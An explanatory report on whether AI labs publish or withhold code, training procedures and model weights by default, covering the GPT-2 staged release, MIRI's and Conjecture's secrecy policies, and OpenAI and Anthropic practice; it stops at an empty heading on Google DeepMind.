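# Publishing or withholding AI research by default: code, training procedures and model weights

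## What can a lab publish or withhold, and what does a default change?

At the end of a research project, an artificial intelligence lab, whether a company, university or nonprofit, decides what to make public. Besides a paper, the project may have produced computer code, data, a list of settings and a trained model. Anything of this sort that the lab could share is an *artifact*. Under *default publication*, the lab releases an artifact unless someone shows a reason to withhold it, whereas *default withholding* requires someone to show a reason for release.

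Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples rather than hand-written rules, developed as a field where researchers published at least their papers by default. That has been changing at frontier labs, the developers whose models are among the most capable of their time. Bratton (2026), in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers...*, described a move by these labs to publish less of their research.

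### The artifacts of one model

Suppose a lab trains a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text a user types in. The model turns out to be unusually good at finding mistakes in other people's software. The people who maintain that software and the people who want to break into it would have much the same use for the model.

The least a lab can share is the claim that its model works. A rival learns from this that such a model is possible, but not how to build one. Evaluation results, the model's scores on tests, also show how well it works and where it fails. Outsiders have to take the scores on trust unless the lab also releases the test questions and the code that ran the tests. For this reason, *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), a scheme for grading releases, lists results, evaluation code and evaluation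 data as separate items.

A lab can also publish or withhold its method. A short description gives a competent team a direction to try. A full description sets out the training procedure: the architecture (how the model's parts connect), the preparation of the data, the order of the training stages, the design of the reward (the score that marks some of the model's answers as better than others during training), and the *hyperparameters*. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training starts, such as the number of layers in the model or the size of the correction it makes after each batch of examples. A team that lacks them can search for good values itself, but *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the search takes extra time and computing power.

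Training code is the training procedure as the lab's computers ran it. It often contains details missing from the paper, so a recipient can learn what the lab did as well as what it reported. The training data lets a recipient repeat the training, given enough computers. It also lets them check things the lab might prefer nobody checked, such as whether the training text included test questions or private or copyrighted material.

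The last thing a lab can publish or withhold is the *weights*, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the bug-finding model on their own machines and train it further for their own purposes, and the lab cannot monitor what they do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that once the public can download a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies or make sure that they all receive a safety update. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its code and data are public.

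Publishing a model's weights is only partial openness, because recipients get the finished model but cannot retrace how the lab made it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which is generally favourable to open release, concedes that nobody can reproduce the training from end to end without the datasets and the training code. According to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), researchers who work with open-weight models often do not have access to the training data, the decisions about what to include in it, or the procedures for shaping the model's answers with human feedback.

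White and colleagues sort seventeen artifacts into three classes, each of which lets outsiders do more than the one below it. The lowest class consists of the architecture, the final weights and some documentation, including test results. That is enough to study the model, modify it and build on it. The middle class adds the code for training and testing, so outsiders can begin to test the developer's claims. The highest class adds the training data, the code that prepared it and copies of the weights saved partway through training, and only this class supports a full reconstruction. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) gives Boltz-1, a model from a machine learning and health group at MIT, as an example of a release that included everything, even the training data.

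### Who has to make the case

The default determines whether researchers must justify withholding their work or publishing it. Coakley and colleagues state that researchers should share code and data by default, and that those who cannot should have to say why. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making advanced AI safe, adopted the opposite rule for most of its work. Under MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), results stay "internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", usually because the release is expected to have a specific safety benefit.

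A lab with either default can still publish one paper and withhold another. Google said in 2019 that it generally sought to share its research but would first review each piece for the risk of abuse. MIRI kept open the option of publishing a withheld finding later or sharing it with chosen outside groups.

A default determines what happens to research when nobody has a strong argument for publishing or withholding it. Suppose a lab finishes a hundred projects in a year, and its reviewers are sure that five would help attackers, sure that sixty are harmless, and undecided about thirty-five. If the lab publishes by default, it releases ninety-five. If it withholds by default, it releases only the projects that someone gives a positive reason to publish, and harmlessness doesn't count as one. If no one has time to argue for them, most of the sixty harmless projects stay unpublished along with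 the thirty-five. A careful lab would withhold the five dangerous projects under either rule, so the choice of default affects the other ninety-five.

A default also changes when researchers judge risk. MIRI's researchers found that they thought more freely when they could discuss an idea internally and worry about its possible misuse only before releasing it widely. MIRI acknowledged that collaboration with outside researchers on the same problems would suffer as a result.

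A lab can set different defaults for different kinds of research output. For example, it could publish papers unless someone objects and withhold model weights unless someone makes the case for releasing them.

### Where the open norm came from

Machine learning inherited its publishing habits from computer science. Researchers in that field have long held that "openness is a fundamental good", as Northwestern University professor Brent Hecht put it in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), which covered MIRI's break with tradition, reported that AI researchers routinely posted their papers first on arXiv, a free online repository without peer review. The field's main conferences also make their papers free to read, and in 2018 researchers protested against plans for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a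 closed-access journal. Companies adopted the same habits. When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their code, and it later released the code and weights of its first large language model, GPT-1, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts.

There were also practical reasons to publish. A machine learning experiment is mostly a program and the data it ran on, so it should be easy to share. Sharing was also needed because researchers kept failing to repeat one another's results. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) attributes these failures partly to missing data, missing code and vague descriptions of training.

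Their paper describes an attempt to address this at NeurIPS, the largest conference in the field. In 2018 NeurIPS allowed authors to attach code. In 2019 it announced it would "expect (but not require)" code with accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm, due after the acceptance decision. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under half to 74.4%. Some researchers objected that their data was confidential or their software proprietary. Others pointed out that few people could afford to rerun the largest experiments even with the code.

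It would be easy to credit the rules with more than they did. Coakley and colleagues used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading conferences, NeurIPS among them, and found that the share of experimental papers offering open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. The rise began before the conferences introduced their checklists for reproducible research, and the checklists did not measurably speed it up. The rules seem to have followed the habit. (The count is also generous, since a paper qualified if it mentioned a link to code, whether or not the link worked or the code was complete.)

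The conference's current rules still favor openness, with exceptions. NeurIPS (2026) encourages authors to submit code and expects enough information for others to reproduce the results. It also tells authors to put safeguards on any model with a high risk of misuse, and to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures when a paper exposes a security weakness. This last practice, *coordinated disclosure*, means telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public.

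Even so, releasing the code, data and model together was never universal, as the 13% figure for 2014 suggests. The field had a strong norm of publishing papers and a weaker but growing norm of publishing code, data and models. *Towards an Understanding of Context Utilization in Code Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 146 papers in one subfield and found that 65 shared code, 57 shared data and only 15 shared weights, while about half shared none of these. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) observed that few researchers or labs always published systems that others could run, and that the reasons were often practical or commercial.

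### Questions for any publication norm

Whittlestone and Ovadya wrote in the year when OpenAI held back the full version of a later language model, GPT-2, over fears of malicious use, and researchers argued over whether it should have. They declined to take a side. Anyone who wants to rethink how AI research gets published, they argued, has to answer at least five questions:

1. What options are there for releasing research?
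2. Under what circumstances should a lab use each of them?
3. What process should govern the decision?
4. Who should take part in it?
5. Who should manage all this, and who should pay for it?

Between publishing everything and withholding everything, a lab can choose what to release, when, and to whom. A lab with a bug-finding model, for example, could publish the paper and keep the weights. It could release a small version now and larger ones later, watching for harm in between (*staged release*). Or it could let outsiders use the model through a service it controls, without handing over the weights (*structured access*).

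A default determines what happens when nobody has made a case for publishing or withholding a piece of research, which falls under the second question on the list. It doesn't determine who reviews such a case or who can overrule the reviewers. A lab could announce that it publishes by default and still let one executive block any paper.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also tried to identify why people disagree about publishing AI research. Some people fear misuse most, while others fear that secrecy will concentrate control of AI in a few rich groups. People also disagree about whether withholding works, since another group may soon build and release the same thing, though even a delay can help if defenders use it. Finally, they have different expectations about future AI. Someone who expects much more dangerous systems soon has a reason to practise restraint now, even on models that do not need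 it.

### What researchers thought in 2019

That autumn Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference, and reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent was asked how openly researchers should share three aspects of research, picked at random from seven, and rated each from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"). Between 143 and 174 people rated each aspect.

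| Aspect of research | Mean score (0–5) |
|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 |
| Results | 4.63 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 |
| Code | 3.74 |
| Training data | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 3.46 |

A score of 4 meant that researchers "need a very strong reason not to share", which closely matches the definition of default publication, and a 3 meant that they "are encouraged to share". On average, respondents supported at least default publication for descriptions of the work, and a weaker norm for the materials another team would need to rerun it. The proportion who thought researchers must share something every time ranged from 84% for a high-level description of the methods to 22% for the trained model.

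Zhang and colleagues also asked the same people whether research institutions should practise *pre-publication review*, an internal check of a result's possible harms before it becomes public. Their definition required a discussion that includes the lead and senior authors, lasts at least an hour and can end in a decision not to publish parts of the work. Asked to take the downsides into account, 59% agreed (20% strongly) and 33% disagreed. Supporting review is compatible with supporting sharing, since a reviewer can start by presuming that the paper will be published.

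The sample consisted of people who publish at conferences, so it probably under-represents those whose employers publish little. The answers are also from 2019, so they reflect the norm that labs later moved away from and are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

### Why a lab might withhold

A lab may withhold an artifact for at least four reasons. The first is concern about misuse. Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested to Axios that a harmful finding might deserve suppression if it was hard to discover but easy to reproduce. The bug-finding model may well fit that description.

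Another reason to withhold research is the fear of speeding up a race, which applies even to competitors who obey the law. MIRI was concerned that insights from safety research might also help others build more capable systems before anyone knew how to control them.

The oldest motive for withholding research is to protect trade secrets. A lab that spent heavily to find a good training procedure may not want to give it to its rivals. A lab may also want to avoid scrutiny. Publishing data exposes it to questions about copyright and privacy, and publishing evaluation code lets outsiders check whether its reported scores were too high.

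Outsiders cannot easily tell the four apart, because in each case they see only that the artifact is missing. The evidence that would distinguish them is usually part of what the lab has withheld. A lab with an honest safety reason often cannot explain it fully, because a detailed account of how attackers could use the model would be of some use to them. A lab's stated reason is therefore weak evidence of its real one. When OpenAI cited malicious use as its reason for withholding GPT-2, one critic suggested that the real aim might be publicity. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures for publication decisions partly so that labs could not cite misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

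A single decision can also have mixed motives. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses confidence, based on several accounts, that frontier labs keep safety research internal, but much less confidence about why. A commenter offered an innocent explanation: methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check also make the systems more capable, so labs would not want to publish them by default. But the post lists commercial explanations that fit the same behaviour. A lab might want to be known as the only safe one, or to be ahead of its competitors when regulation tightens, and safer models are often more useful to customers. A lab with such mixed motives could give the respectable reason and leave out the others without lying.

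## What did the staged release of GPT-2 show?

In 2019 OpenAI withheld a language model, GPT-2, on safety grounds and then released it in steps over nine months. This was the first prominent case of its kind. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. Given a few lines, it could write a page or more of coherent prose, but a good sample usually took a few tries, and the model sometimes made factual mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

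GPT-2 is very weak by present standards. By 2024, training a model of its class from scratch cost around $20 (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Its staged release therefore provides little evidence about how to handle a dangerous model, but it is a useful test of whether a lab can hold a model back for a while, learn something in the meantime and persuade other labs to go along.

### From February to November

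OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in a post titled *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained four versions, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (weights). It published a paper, the smallest version and the code for generating text with it. It held back the three larger versions, the training code and the dataset because it feared people would use the technology to write fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam.

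The post gave no schedule for releasing the rest. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it publicly in six months. Only in May, in an update to the same post, did it present the plan as a staged release. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) set out the timeline in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the process:

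| 2019 | What OpenAI released | Models still withheld |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124-million-parameter model, paper | 355 million, 774 million, 1.5 billion |
| May | 355-million model, sample outputs from all four models, part of the dataset | 774 million, 1.5 billion |
| August | 774-million model, first version of the report | 1.5 billion |
| November | 1.5-billion model, updated report | none |

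OpenAI published the paper in the usual way but applied default withholding to the larger models, without knowing whether they were dangerous.

### What OpenAI watched for

Staged release is meant to let a lab learn about the risks of a large model from what people do with a smaller one. Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text out of each model size, how soon others were likely to publish something similar, and how much demand there was for harmless uses. It also looked for misuse of the version already out by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements.

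Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers into three tiers: people with few skills, people who could build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. By watching forums, OpenAI could learn something about the first two tiers but almost nothing about the state-sponsored groups, which Solaiman and colleagues thought the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2.

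OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access to the larger models, and by August it had four partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed fake news written by the model, and a terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognize GPT-2's text after the model was *fine-tuned*, or trained further on a narrower set of writing.

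The standard agreement required partners to report every four weeks and to submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. A lab that picks its own examiners and can veto their papers has some protection from criticism, even if it never uses the veto. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, partly because auditors might otherwise fear losing access if they shared unflattering results.

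In its August announcement, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan to release the largest one. It did not specify how much misuse would change the plan, or how convincing the fake text would have to be. That makes it hard to tell afterwards whether OpenAI released the largest model because the evidence met a standard or because release had become the expected outcome.

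Staged release also fails if the weights leak early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to release the weights afterwards. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### What the studies found

OpenAI's August announcement included a first result from Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. In the same post, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model and wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

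Kreps and McCain then repeated the work without human selection. They had GPT-2 continue the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about a seized North Korean ship, and showed the stories to 200 people for each model size. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, which gave a credibility score from 1 to 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and in November OpenAI cited the small increase as a reason for releasing the largest.

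That reasoning is sound up to a point, since withholding a model does little good if an almost equally convincing one is already public. But OpenAI had itself released that other model three months earlier. Smaller steps make each approval easier, so a lab that compares each model only with the one before can approve a long series of releases without ever asking whether it would have gone straight from the first model to the last.

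OpenAI built a detector that recognized text from the largest model about 95% of the time, but wrote that this was too low for the detector to be used on its own. In August it had said that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them written by a machine, and its detector classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 written by people, so people wrote more than four out of five of the flagged posts. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990.

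People could also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model. A simpler detector's accuracy fell to 76% when OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned it on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writings, and it produced propaganda that mostly matched the intended ideology. They then tested a detector built for GROVER, a similar model, on a small sample. It missed most of the propaganda but almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even a few flagged posts from one account would be grounds for suspicion.

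OpenAI found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it saw no code or documentation and no sign that anyone was actually doing it. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed their interest to press coverage of the February announcement, which suggests that OpenAI's warning had itself attracted some people interested in misuse. By November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while acknowledging that it could not see every threat.

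### Who else could build it

OpenAI had conceded from the start that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a replica of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in June and announced that he would publish it. After talking to other researchers, he decided not to, because he wanted to support a norm of caution. His model also turned out to be poor. In an *Addendum* to his posts, he reported its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model's prediction is spread across, and his model's was 109, against 8.6 for GPT-2. Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. He blamed differences in training setup and hyperparameters, which OpenAI had not fully described.

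Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University got further, announcing in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience in language modeling had built a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000. The team adapted the published code for GROVER to replace GPT-2's unpublished training code, and found many of GROVER's hyperparameters "readily reusable". They released the weights in August, soon after OpenAI had released its 774-million-parameter model.

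OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for nine months, but this kept a model of its kind from the public for about six, because people could download a near-equivalent during the last three. OpenAI knew that others had released larger language models by then. It explained in November that it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

Other developers also held back for a time. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, which had built GROVER, initially kept its largest version private. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, withheld some of its own, and the startup AI21 Labs released only a size that was already public. Not every replica that stayed private can be credited to OpenAI's example, since some of the groups OpenAI spoke to were working on proprietary systems. OpenAI also struggled to find out how far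 others had got. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they were "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts", which made it harder to judge the value of waiting, since that depended on what others were about to publish.

### The argument over the decision

Days after the announcement, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton complained on his blog *Approximately Correct* that OpenAI had presented an ordinary advance as a breakthrough. He called the work "straight down the middle of the mainstream NLP research" (NLP, or natural language processing, is the study of programs that handle human language). He wrote that any of tens of labs could be expected to produce the same thing in a month or two, so withholding it achieved nothing.

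Lipton was roughly right about how many groups could build such a model. But he concluded too quickly that it would soon be public, because some of those who could have released one chose to wait. His complaint about hype holds up better. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, as The Next Web recounted in *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, and the *Guardian* told its readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. Lipton still found it plausible that OpenAI was sincerely worried as well as seeking attention.

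The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that a few journalists could use the full model while academics could not, and that OpenAI had published a bare list of dangers instead of a proper risk assessment. OpenAI later partly met both complaints with its four partners and its long report. EFF worried more about the culture of openness. Companies already had commercial reasons to keep data and code to themselves, and the expectation that everyone would publish was one of the few pressures against doing so. If a respected lab broke with that expectation, others might decide that they could too. Frontier labs later published less, but the same commercial reasons would explain that, so it is hard to say how much GPT-2 contributed.

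EFF also accused OpenAI of misusing the term "responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated disclosure, because OpenAI had no software vendor to warn and no date for publication. The releases from May onward resolved the objection about the date. The objection about the vendor was sound, and it applies to many possible misuses of language models.

That October, the law professor Rebecca Crootof defended OpenAI in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019). She argued that OpenAI had started a conversation the field needed, whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold. She accepted that a lab might exaggerate a danger to excuse self-interested secrecy, and proposed that the lab disclose what its system can do and why it is holding back, so that others can judge whether the secrecy is justified. This would work only where outsiders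 can check the lab's description, and in February they could check little of OpenAI's. Crootof also had ties to OpenAI, which had thanked her for comments on a draft of its February post, and she thanked two of its staff for conversations that informed her article.

In March 2019 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, held a dinner with OpenAI to find out whether other researchers would accept some kind of review. Guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish a paper, code, training data and a trained model that might have malicious uses. One of the inventions they considered was a system for finding software vulnerabilities, much like the bug-finding model described earlier.

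Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley reported on the evening in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* The guests doubted that one company's review could keep a result from the public permanently, since another lab might publish it within months or a few years. They thought it more realistic to ask how long publication would be delayed and what defenders could do in that time. Many added that it is easier to prevent harm when choosing and designing a project than after finishing it.

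In a survey after the dinner, 20 researchers split into three camps. One wanted openness in almost all cases, another thought review before publication could be useful, and the third preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that any restrictions on publication should follow rules shared across the field. The sample is small, but the result only partly supports OpenAI, which EFF had criticized for acting alone under its own rules.

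### What one case can settle

No large harm followed the release of GPT-2, but this does not show whether the delay was needless or a useful trial of a precaution that later models might need.

The Brown replica slightly favors the view that the delay was needless, at least for GPT-2 itself. Anyone could download the replica from August, without any monitoring by OpenAI, and OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse in November. But three months is a short time, and the most capable abusers would have been the hardest to spot. Nobody measured how much the delay hindered researchers who had to work without the larger models.

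The staged release showed that a lab could publish a paper while holding back the weights, arrange outside studies before the next release, and get some competitors to cooperate for a few months. It did not test whether a lab would stop a release partway, because every stage went ahead. Nobody learned what OpenAI would have done if a partner had reported alarming results, or if a rival had been earning money from a similar model in the meantime.

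Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director during the staged release, recalled "wild-eyed technologists" making "very confident claims" in *Import AI 375* (2024), though the February post was more hedged than that. He compared forecasting AI to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing badly wrong. For its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights and sold access instead of repeating the staged release.

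## How do labs now decide which research to publish?

OpenAI treated GPT-2 as a special case, but a lab that finishes many projects a year needs a standing rule for its papers, training procedures and code. Two small organizations have explained their rules in detail. MIRI began withholding most of its research by default in 2018. Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022 to work on AI safety, published its policy the same year. The largest labs have said far less about how they decide, so outsiders must infer their rules from short public statements, press reports and staff recollections.

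The table sorts the main cases by the reason given for withholding.

| Organization | What it holds back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Most research results | Safety, and faster research |
| Conjecture | Projects that could speed up AI progress | Safety |
| Anthropic | Research on making models more capable | Safety |
| OpenAI | Architecture, computing, data and training method of GPT-4 | Competition and safety |
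| Google DeepMind | "Strategic" papers on generative AI, for six months | Competition, according to staff |

### MIRI's "nondisclosed-by-default" rule

MIRI wanted a theory of how to build powerful AI systems that reliably do what people intend. Its executive director at the time, Nate Soares, thought it very hard to predict whether such a theory would also help people who only wanted more powerful systems. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) illustrated the problem with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a computation, which makes the answer more trustworthy but never speeds up the work, so publishing it would not help anyone racing to build more powerful systems. Probability theory cannot by itself recognize cats in photographs, but researchers relied on it to invent the programs that can. MIRI ought to spread its theory as widely as possible if it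 resembled interval arithmetic, but publishing it might do harm if it resembled probability theory, and it could take years to find out which. Soares concluded that MIRI should be slow to release its results.

Besides the danger of publishing, Soares thought that most of MIRI's ideas were too half-formed to be much use to anyone else, and that writing them up took time away from research. He compared them to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism over hundreds of pages. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations. These points apply just as well to harmless research, so a lab might adopt MIRI's rule simply because its staff dislike writing papers.

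The evidence that secrecy helped MIRI's researchers think more freely is their own impressions. For example, they reported that brainstorming went further at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group without a lengthy process.

Each release required an explicit decision, but Soares did not say who would make it, and he described no levels of secrecy. MIRI made exceptions for individuals. For example, Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019, arranged with MIRI for his own research to stay public by default.

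MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get criticism from outsiders and show donors that the work was worth funding. It also expected keeping secrets to take effort. Soares called these drawbacks substantial but predicted that the policy would, on balance, speed up MIRI's research significantly.

Two years later the research had stalled. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory.

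When MIRI announced the policy, OpenAI's Jack Clark told Axios that it was useful if only because it would generate data on the consequences. The data proved hard to interpret, because ambitious research often fails whether or not it is secret, and nobody ran the same project in public for comparison. Because of the secrecy, few outside critics had a chance to find a flaw in the theory while MIRI was still working on it. MIRI's rule also gives staff little reason to write up failures, because publishing a dead end rarely offers a specific safety benefit, even though it could save another team from trying the same thing.

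MIRI kept the rule after the project failed. In 2020 it still withheld most of its other research by default, and it warned that the work it published was unrepresentative of the whole. The rule now matters less because MIRI announced in its next strategy update that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research.

### Could outsiders judge MIRI's work?

A donor who cannot read a lab's research has to trust that the research is good. In 2019 a reviewer of AI safety charities objected to MIRI's secrecy for this reason. The reviewer pointed out that MIRI might have produced nothing worth publishing, or that its researchers might enjoy believing they had exciting secrets. Talented people have spent years on pointless work in isolation.

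A supporter of MIRI replied that secrecy had changed little, since few academics had examined the work even when it was public. MIRI had been cautious before it had a formal rule, taking almost six months to decide whether to release *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

This is a fair answer to the suspicion that MIRI withheld work to hide a lack of results, but it does not help a donor judge the quality of that work. The supporter partly conceded this. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had reportedly thought poorly of MIRI's research until the logical induction paper came out, so the supporter wanted MIRI to keep writing up a few clear results.

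MIRI's finances survived the policy. Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million in 2020, and with support on that scale MIRI skipped its formal winter fundraiser. But large funders, unlike small donors, can ask questions in private.

Small donors raised the issue again at MIRI's 2025 fundraiser. A forum user asked for a list of recent outputs with their costs, and suggested that MIRI could describe even its dangerous projects by hours spent, general type of work and whether they were ongoing. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving a personal opinion, answered that MIRI published no exhaustive list because it wanted to be free to try many unusual things without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI. He said MIRI sought donors who were comfortable with that. Sabien called the research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing.

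Sabien's reply explains why the list is missing but leaves the donor no better informed. The forum user's suggestion seems sensible, because knowing how many hours were spent on an abandoned project would hardly help a rival AI developer.

### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Connor Leahy, the student who decided in 2019 not to publish his replica of GPT-2, later helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer community that builds language models in the open. He found it difficult to hold back a dangerous idea in such a community. When he became head of Conjecture, he chose to withhold research by default because this left time to think before publishing, which cannot be undone.

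An *infohazard* is information that could do harm by spreading. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* covers only information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. The obvious examples are code and techniques for training networks faster. Conjecture also counted the fact that it was using, or was interested in, a technique others had already published, since this could draw attention to the technique. The policy explicitly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company.

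Each project has one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open the project further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Agreement of everyone on the list and the coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another lab | Agreement of all project members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Everyone | – |

Conjecture's coordinator, Leahy, has access to every secret and private project. Anyone can ask him to start a project as secret, and he must justify a refusal. Publishing a private project is much harder, because a single member can block it, and so can the outsiders. The outsiders Conjecture had in mind were all AI safety researchers, who could be expected to share its worries. The list included nobody to represent the people who would use the research.

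Conjecture explained the short lists with arithmetic. If each person independently keeps a secret with probability *p*, all *n* people keep it with probability *pⁿ*. At *p* = 0.95, a secret has a 77% chance of staying secret if five people know it and a 21% chance if 30 do.

Under Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, anyone who leaks on purpose loses their job, executives included. Leahy decides whether a leak was deliberate, unless he is the suspect, in which case a colleague decides. Staff should share secrets by word of mouth rather than in writing where they can, which reduces leaks but also leaves less of a record for anyone checking a decision later. Keeping the policy itself secret would be a breach. Under the version on the company's website, staff must admit, if asked directly, that they are following rules that hide things.

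Readers of Conjecture's policy pointed out that a busy coordinator could hold up every project, and that unanimous agreement gets harder to reach as a project grows. One reader complained that Conjecture had described a process but given little guidance on which ideas were dangerous, leaving that to the judgment of project leaders and the coordinator. Conjecture had promised quarterly reviews and better guidelines after some months of trial.

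Another reader asked for a report in six months on how the policy was working and noted that Conjecture might struggle to write one without leaking something. The rules do not show how many projects became secret or whether any later became public.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

In its 2018 charter, which Axios quoted in its article on MIRI, OpenAI expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

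By March 2023 OpenAI was also citing commercial concerns. Its technical report on GPT-4, a far more capable successor to GPT-2, gave test results and discussed risks at length, but it omitted the architecture (including the number of parameters), the hardware, the amount of computing, the dataset construction and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons. It said it planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

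Competition and safety are hard to separate as reasons here. Few criminals could have afforded to train a model of that size, so the missing details would mainly have helped well-funded competitors. A lab that cared only about profit would want to withhold the details from them, and so would a lab that feared a race to build dangerous systems. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more salient reason for now, though he expected safety to become more important.

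Other companies also became more secretive. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in early 2024 that technology firms had attracted academics for a decade by promising they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT succeeded, the leading AI firms asked employees to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Bratton's 2026 account of frontier labs publishing less suggests that the trend has continued.

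In a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research aimed at making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. A commenter in a forum thread, *What organizations other than Conjecture have esp public*, quoted Anthropic's description of its procedure. It considered every release case by case, including safety research, and weighed the expected benefit to safety against the risk of accelerating AI. It used a formal infohazard review for difficult cases.

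Anthropic's reasoning is close to MIRI's, but Anthropic sells AI models and MIRI does not. A company that cared only about profit would also keep its methods for improving models secret, so Anthropic's withholding them is weak evidence about its motives. Its willingness to publish safety research that could help competitors is a better test of those motives.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

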